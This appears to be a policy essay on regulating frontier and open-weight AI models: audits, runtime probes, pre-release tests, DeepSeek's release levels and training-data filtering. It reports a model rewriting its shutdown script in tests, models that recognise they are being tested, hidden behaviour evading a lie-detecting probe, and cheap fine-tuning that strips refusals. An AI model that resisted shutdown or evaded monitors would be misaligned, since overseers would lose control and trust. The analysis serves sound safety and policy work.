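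The rules on independence are stricter. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. Accenture owns one of Anthropic's evaluators and has a joint business group with Anthropic, which might raise questions under this rule if the evaluator wanted to become Anthropic's auditor.

#### The accord and federal proposals

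On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Courts can't enforce the accord, so a company that promised monitoring and then stopped would break the law only if the promise also appeared somewhere binding, such as a framework under SB 315.

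Stronger federal rules are at an early stage. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license organisations to audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. If Congress passed such a law, Illinois could let developers comply with its own act by following the federal rules, but only if those rules required equivalent audits and incident reports.

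### One model offered three ways

Suppose that in 2028 a developer with yearly revenue of $2 billion trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both the EU and the Illinois thresholds. The developer offers the model through its own API and licenses it to a phone maker, which builds it into an operating system. The developer also publishes the weights, and a hosting company downloads them and serves the model to its own customers.

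| Route | Who can run the check? | Who has a legal duty to control the risk? | Where is the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | The developer | The developer | The law doesn't specify a check or a detection rate |
| Phone's operating system | The phone maker | Usually the developer | The phone maker may be bound only by its contract |
| Download served by a host | The host | The developer, when it decides to publish | Nobody has to run a check on the hosted model |

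When a model is served **through an API**, the company with the legal duty also runs the forward pass. If its Model Report or Illinois framework relies on a probe, the company can't claim that someone else was responsible for running the probe.

**On the phone**, one company controls the software and another trained the model. The Illinois act doesn't cover the phone maker, because it didn't train the model. The developer "deploys" the model under that act when it lets the phone maker combine it with other software. In the EU, the developer remains the provider. Under the Code, it should consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate its model, so it could require the probe in the licence and rely on that requirement in its risk assessment. If the phone maker left out the probe, it would break the contract, and the developer would have to reconsider whether the risk was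 still acceptable. If the phone maker instead had the model developed for it and sold the model under its own name, it would be the provider and could both run the check and be legally responsible for it.

In practice, a model this large wouldn't fit on a phone, and smaller models are likely to escape these duties altogether. A common estimate puts training at six operations per weight for each token of training text. A model with 3 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need

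6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^23 operations

This is enough training compute for the EU to treat the model as general-purpose, since the indicative threshold is 10^23 floating-point operations. But it is only about 1/56 of the EU threshold for systemic risk and less than 1/500 of the Illinois threshold. Unless the Commission designated the model individually, neither the phone maker nor the developer would have to mitigate systemic risk, whether or not the model had a probe.

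The gap in the law is clearest when a third party downloads the model and hosts it. The developer must assess the risk before it publishes the weights, and the Illinois act's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying and modification. The host could run the probe but has no duty to, because it didn't develop the model. It is therefore not the provider under the AI Act or, on the ordinary reading of the Illinois act, a frontier developer.

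Modifying the model will rarely change the host's legal position in the EU. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation, which in this example is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. By the same estimate, fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, or 1/11,000 of the threshold. Somebody could therefore remove a model's refusals and republish it while staying far below the threshold. If the original figure isn't available for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less than that too.

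The Illinois definition of a frontier developer is less clear because it adds the computation from fine-tuning to that of the original training run. A court could read it to cover anyone who fine-tunes a model whose total training computation exceeds 10^26 operations, or only companies that do that much training themselves. Even under the broader reading, a host with less than $500 million in revenue would mainly have to publish basic information about the model and report incidents.

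A drafter could close this gap by placing a separate duty on any company that runs a sufficiently capable model for customers, regardless of who trained it. Lowering the training thresholds instead would cover more developers but still leave out companies that only host models.

### Objections to inspecting monitoring records

#### Trade secrets and security

Developers can object that records of a probe's scores and thresholds would reveal how their safeguards work. Competitors could copy the design, and attackers could use the details to find requests that score just below the threshold.

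This is a strong objection to publishing the records but a weaker one to inspecting them in confidence. The AI Act requires the authorities to keep trade secrets confidential. In Illinois, the auditor gets unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and any other material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copying. The auditor can still replay exchanges if the developer provides a suitable computer on site. The auditor's working papers and the unredacted report are also exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

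Illinois may protect developers too much by letting them redact the audit report that regulators see. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive a redacted copy, and if they ask to see the report itself, the developer can still redact it. The grounds include trade secrets and cybersecurity, which could easily cover a passage about a faulty probe. The developer must describe and justify each redaction where possible, but the attorney general, the only person who can sue, might never read that passage. A new rule would do better to follow the EU's approach to the Model Report and give the regulator the full text while keeping it from the public.

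#### Privacy

The other main objection concerns customers. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. An alarm record can also link a named customer to a suspicion of building a weapon, and that suspicion is often wrong.

One reply is that the provider's computers have already processed the customer's text, so an inspector who sees only the time, score and action learns little more about the customer. The Code's suggested monitoring methods include privacy-preserving logging and analysis of metadata. Inspectors can also rely partly on their own test prompts.

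These replies don't cover dismissed alarms, which an inspector can't judge without the text. A rule could let inspectors read the text for a small random sample of them, with names removed and the text kept on the provider's premises. The sample would exclude customers whose contracts forbid storage, unless the law overrode those contracts.

Keeping the records creates a risk of theft. The Code requires providers to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years, but they don't need to keep records of ordinary exchanges that long. A provider could delete those records after the auditor has drawn its sample and keep only the cryptographic commitment, which contains no readable text.

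## What can be required before release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no rule can make every user run a check on it. Before then, the developer holds the only copies and can still retrain the model, offer it only through an API or cancel the release. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which a rule can set conditions that the developer can meet and an auditor can check.

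### What internal evidence can show

An auditor who can read a model's activations may notice things that its answers don't show. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors of open-weight models full access to weights and internal states. Outside testers often have less access. For example, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek commissioned, relied entirely on tests through an API.

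Internal access can reveal knowledge that a developer has tried to delete. Tse and colleagues cite research on "unlearning", which trains a finished model to forget dangerous material. The leading methods hid the knowledge instead of removing it. Attackers recovered it by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples, or by editing certain directions in its activations.

A probe could reveal before release that a model still has knowledge its answers don't show. Suppose a model answers 26% of four-option questions about pathogens correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. If a probe on its activations picks the right option 70% of the time, on questions not used to train the probe, the knowledge is probably still there. The auditor should also run the test on a model that never learned the subject. If a probe reaches 70% there too, the answers can be predicted from the wording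 of the questions.

Internal access can also help when a model recognises that it is being tested. Concordia AI saw this often on some benchmarks, including one on whether models resist being shut down, and advises interpreting those results with care. An auditor with access to the weights could train a probe to detect this recognition and exclude the affected runs, or suppress the corresponding internal pattern and repeat the test.

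A clean result applies only to the conditions the auditor tested. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie-detecting probe flagged almost nothing when the test model classified the user as a non-paying customer, because the model's hidden behaviour was switched off.

A pre-release check of a model's internal states covers only the weights the auditor examined. Someone who fine-tunes a download creates a different model, with different activations and possibly with skills the original lacked. Knowing that the original had no hidden goals does little to prevent misuse, because a person who wants malware supplies the goal. A bad internal finding can be reason enough not to release the weights openly, but a clean one can't show that modified copies will be safe.

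### A release test in order

A rule could require the developer to take these steps before publishing any weights:

1. List the safeguards on which the safety argument depends, and remove every one that a user can discard. This includes text filters, probes, account bans, the system prompt and the licence. Refusal training goes too, unless outsiders have tried hard to remove it and failed.
2. Test the model in that state for dangerous capabilities.
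3. Modify the model as a hostile user would, and test it again.
4. Compare the worst result with a risk threshold chosen before the tests.
5. Choose between open download, download for approved users, hosted access and delay.

#### What the model loses with its filters

In Concordia AI's tests, attackers who adapted their prompts to the defences lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails, which a downloaded copy lacks, improved the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. In the shutdown tests, the model rewrote the script that would have shut it down in 12% of relevant cases with guardrails and 40% without. The model's recognition that it was being tested may have distorted these shutdown results, among others.

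#### Attacking the model before others do

Removing the filters before testing isn't enough, because the model may still refuse requests and so appear less capable than it is. Tse and colleagues call testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight release. The tests would also cover other changes users can make, such as steering activations, editing or merging weights, and quantisation.

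In 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, deliberately trained the model for malicious tasks, and concluded that the resulting model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged the result by its own framework and without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

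The developer also has to decide how strong its test attacks should be. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like the developer's own. A test limited to what a typical user could do would be too weak, because typical users can download copies from which others have removed the safety checks.

Even a thorough test leaves room for a successful attack. Suppose a developer tries 40 randomly chosen fine-tuning set-ups and all of them fail. By the formula used earlier for false alarms, up to 7.2% of such set-ups could still succeed:

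1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.072

If 1,000 people try one set-up each, as many as 72 might succeed, and only one of them has to upload the modified model. People will also invent new attacks after the developer's test.

#### Setting the threshold

A developer can compare the result with a fixed limit or with what people can already download. The second comparison measures marginal risk:

added risk = risk with the new model − risk with the models already available

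Publishing a model adds little risk if an existing model gives an attacker the same help, but small additions accumulate, as Tse and colleagues warn. A rule that limits the risk added by each release therefore also needs a fixed limit on the total. If it only requires each release to add at most five points on some risk scale, ten releases that add three points each will all pass and raise the total by 30.

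Tse and colleagues recommend setting that limit through an overall judgement that weighs the model's capabilities, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which it will run against society's ability to withstand the harm. They don't propose a number, but they argue that the limit should be lower for open weights than for an API, because the developer can't step in after release. A drafter who wants a test that a model can clearly fail would need a more precise rule. It might, for instance, bar publication if a fine-tuned copy raises novices' success on a specified laboratory task by more than five percentage points.

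### DeepSeek's three levels

In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised DeepSeek for releasing V3.2, an open-weight model, with documentation that didn't mention any pre-release safety tests. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them. On 3 December 2026, it published the summary of a policy that sets conditions for releasing weights.

DeepSeek now approves hosted access and open weights separately. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company rates each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model can have different ratings in different areas, so a high risk in one is not averaged out by lower risks in the others.

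| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No publication unless a red-line analysis documents a sufficient safety margin; committee approval |

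According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek sets red lines, which are outcomes it treats as unacceptable. Before publishing any model, DeepSeek also tests it without the filters of its online service. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous capability.

As written, the policy imposes real constraints, and its tests without filters match the second step of the release test. But accounts in TechNode and the Chinese press don't mention tests after hostile fine-tuning. If DeepSeek tests only the original model without filters, it will measure only how the model behaves with its refusal training intact.

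#### A moving standard

The levels depend on what other companies have released. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill and DeepSeek has a candidate that scores 62, which makes the candidate L2. If a competitor then releases an open-weight model that scores 65, the candidate becomes L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis, although it is as dangerous as before.

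Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 in five areas and found its dangerous capabilities to be below those of both the best open-weight and the best closed models in every area. On those findings, the model would be L1 in all five, even though its resistance to attack was weak without guardrails. Concordia AI cautions that lower dangerous capabilities don't necessarily mean lower risk in use.

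#### Who decides

According to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from teams including management, safety, legal, product and operations, and invites outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek keeps the people who evaluate a model separate from those who release it, and that future model cards will state which risks it assessed and why it chose to publish.

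DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and it doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. An outsider could therefore confirm that DeepSeek claims to have a margin, but not how large the margin is. A rule based on DeepSeek's policy should give a regulator or independent evaluator access to the analysis before the weights go online.

#### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

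Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, sort models into zones by the risk that remains after mitigation. A model is in the green zone only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and any likely modification, including a maliciously fine-tuned copy. Developers could publish green-zone models in full, but would stage or restrict release in the yellow zone and suspend release in the red zone.

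This deals with the main weakness of DeepSeek's L1, because a competitor's release doesn't automatically make a model's fine-tuned copies acceptable. But DeepSeek's policy also covers loss of control, which Tse and colleagues leave out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. A drafter could combine DeepSeek's separate ratings for each area with the framework's test of modified copies.

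Concordia AI helped write both this framework and the separate one from which DeepSeek takes its red-line categories. DeepSeek also paid Concordia AI to evaluate V4 Pro. Concordia AI says it agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Even so, a regulator would want more than one organisation able to do this work.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and so can't output it. This protection needs no runtime check and applies to every copy of the weights. Tse and colleagues consider it one of the most durable defences for open weights.

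In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then decided which ones to drop. The researchers later tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and the filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

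For comparison, the best tamper-resistant methods lasted only several hundred steps in independent tests. But the attack on the filtered models was still cheap. By the estimate of six operations per weight for each token, it took

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) = 1.2 × 10^19 operations

A single H100 chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second could do this in about nine hours. The experiment therefore shows that filtering withstands an attacker with a small budget, but not whether it would withstand a well-funded team. Such a team would also need to find suitable text, which may be harder than paying for the computing time.

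The filtered models could still use dangerous material that appeared in the prompt or came from a search tool. A release test should therefore give the model documents and search tools, as an attacker would.

Researchers also do not know exactly which training texts produce which abilities. Filtering seems better suited to removing specialised facts about pathogens than hacking skills, which draw on the same programming knowledge that makes a model useful. Some Chinese developers are nevertheless trying to limit cyber skills. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report from December 2026, states that Alibaba and Tencent have released models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities, but does not explain how.

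An auditor can't easily verify a filter by reading the training data. If 299 randomly chosen documents contain nothing dangerous, just under 1% of the collection could still be dangerous, which is nearly 10 million documents in a collection of a billion. A better test is to try teaching the finished model the missing subject. The developer has to decide on filtering before training begins, because adding it later means training a new model.

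### Whether to restrict the most capable weights

Supporters of restriction argue mainly that publication is permanent. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator found to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually took it down, but copies still circulate. If a release is delayed by six months, users lose six months of access, but a premature release can't be undone. The argument also applies only to the few models near the frontier, so most open-weight models could still be released as they are now.

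People who want to keep these weights open answer that one company's restraint may achieve little because attackers can switch to another developer's model, perhaps one that has had less testing. Withholding weights also hurts defenders, such as a hospital that can't send its records to an outside company but can run an open-weight model on its own machines to look for security flaws or investigate a break-in. Researchers also need public weights to study activations, as Duan and Shire and Kim did.

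Withholding a model changes little, and publishing it adds little risk, if a similarly capable model is already available. The benefit of withholding and the danger of publishing both grow with the gap in capability between the model and the best available alternative. Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of that gap, which can be measured, at least for a particular model and risk area.

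It is harder to establish how much harm open weights have already caused. At the end of 2025, Transformer reported few known concrete examples of serious harm from DeepSeek's models, although there had been reports of cyberattacks. This is weak evidence of safety because nobody monitors what people do with downloaded copies, and newer models are more capable. Published safety tests are also scarce. The Bulgarian report cites an October 2026 analysis by the research company SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

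#### Releasing in stages

Staged release is meant to provide some of the benefits of openness before a developer publishes the weights, which can't be undone. In 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

The value of each release stage depends on what people can do before the next one. If defenders use a model to find flaws in widely used software, they can repair them before attackers get the weights. Many biological threats have no equivalent repair, so for those a stage mainly allows more testing. Staged release therefore suits cyber risks better than biological ones. If filtering hasn't removed the dangerous biological knowledge from a model, the case for withholding its weights is stronger than the case for releasing them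 in stages. For both kinds of risk, the developer must be willing to cancel the last stage, because if it has already promised to publish on a fixed date, the earlier stages only delay the release.

Özcan and colleagues want common standards that set thresholds for open release, along with better safeguards and investment in society's ability to cope with misuse. Shared thresholds would also help with displacement, because a developer that withheld a model would have less reason to fear that a competitor would publish a similar one.

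### How long monitoring of closed models covers a capability

A law that requires checks only from closed-API providers fully covers a new capability until somebody publishes a comparable open-weight model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. With that lag, a capability that closed providers first offer in January 2027 would be available for download between May and August. Illinois allowed about 18 months between passing its AI safety law and requiring developers to follow a published framework, more than twice the longest estimated lag.

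The estimate covers one kind of task and one leading open model, so the lag in biology or persuasion could be different. Other measures are hard to convert into time. In September 2025, Özcan and colleagues put open models about 15% behind closed ones in performance. That gap would be about a year if closed models were improving by 15% a year, but about six months if they were improving by 30%.

The period ends as soon as any developer that can match the closed model releases its weights. Suppose five developers could match it after 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12 months. If the first four agree to withhold their weights, the capability stays off download sites for 12 months instead of 5. If the developer at 6 months refuses and the other three still withhold theirs, the agreement delays the release by only one month.

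DeepSeek's L3 conditions may not lengthen the period much. If open models usually trail closed ones by several months, most new open models will be L1 or L2. A developer with an L3 model can also wait until closed competitors improve, when the same weights would become L2. Publishing them would still require a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but there would no longer be a presumption against it.

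Monitoring closed APIs remains useful after a comparable open model appears, because many people will keep using hosted services. But a determined attacker can then avoid the check by using the open model. If a capability is so dangerous that four to seven months of full coverage is too little, the law has to apply to developers of open-weight models before they release the weights.
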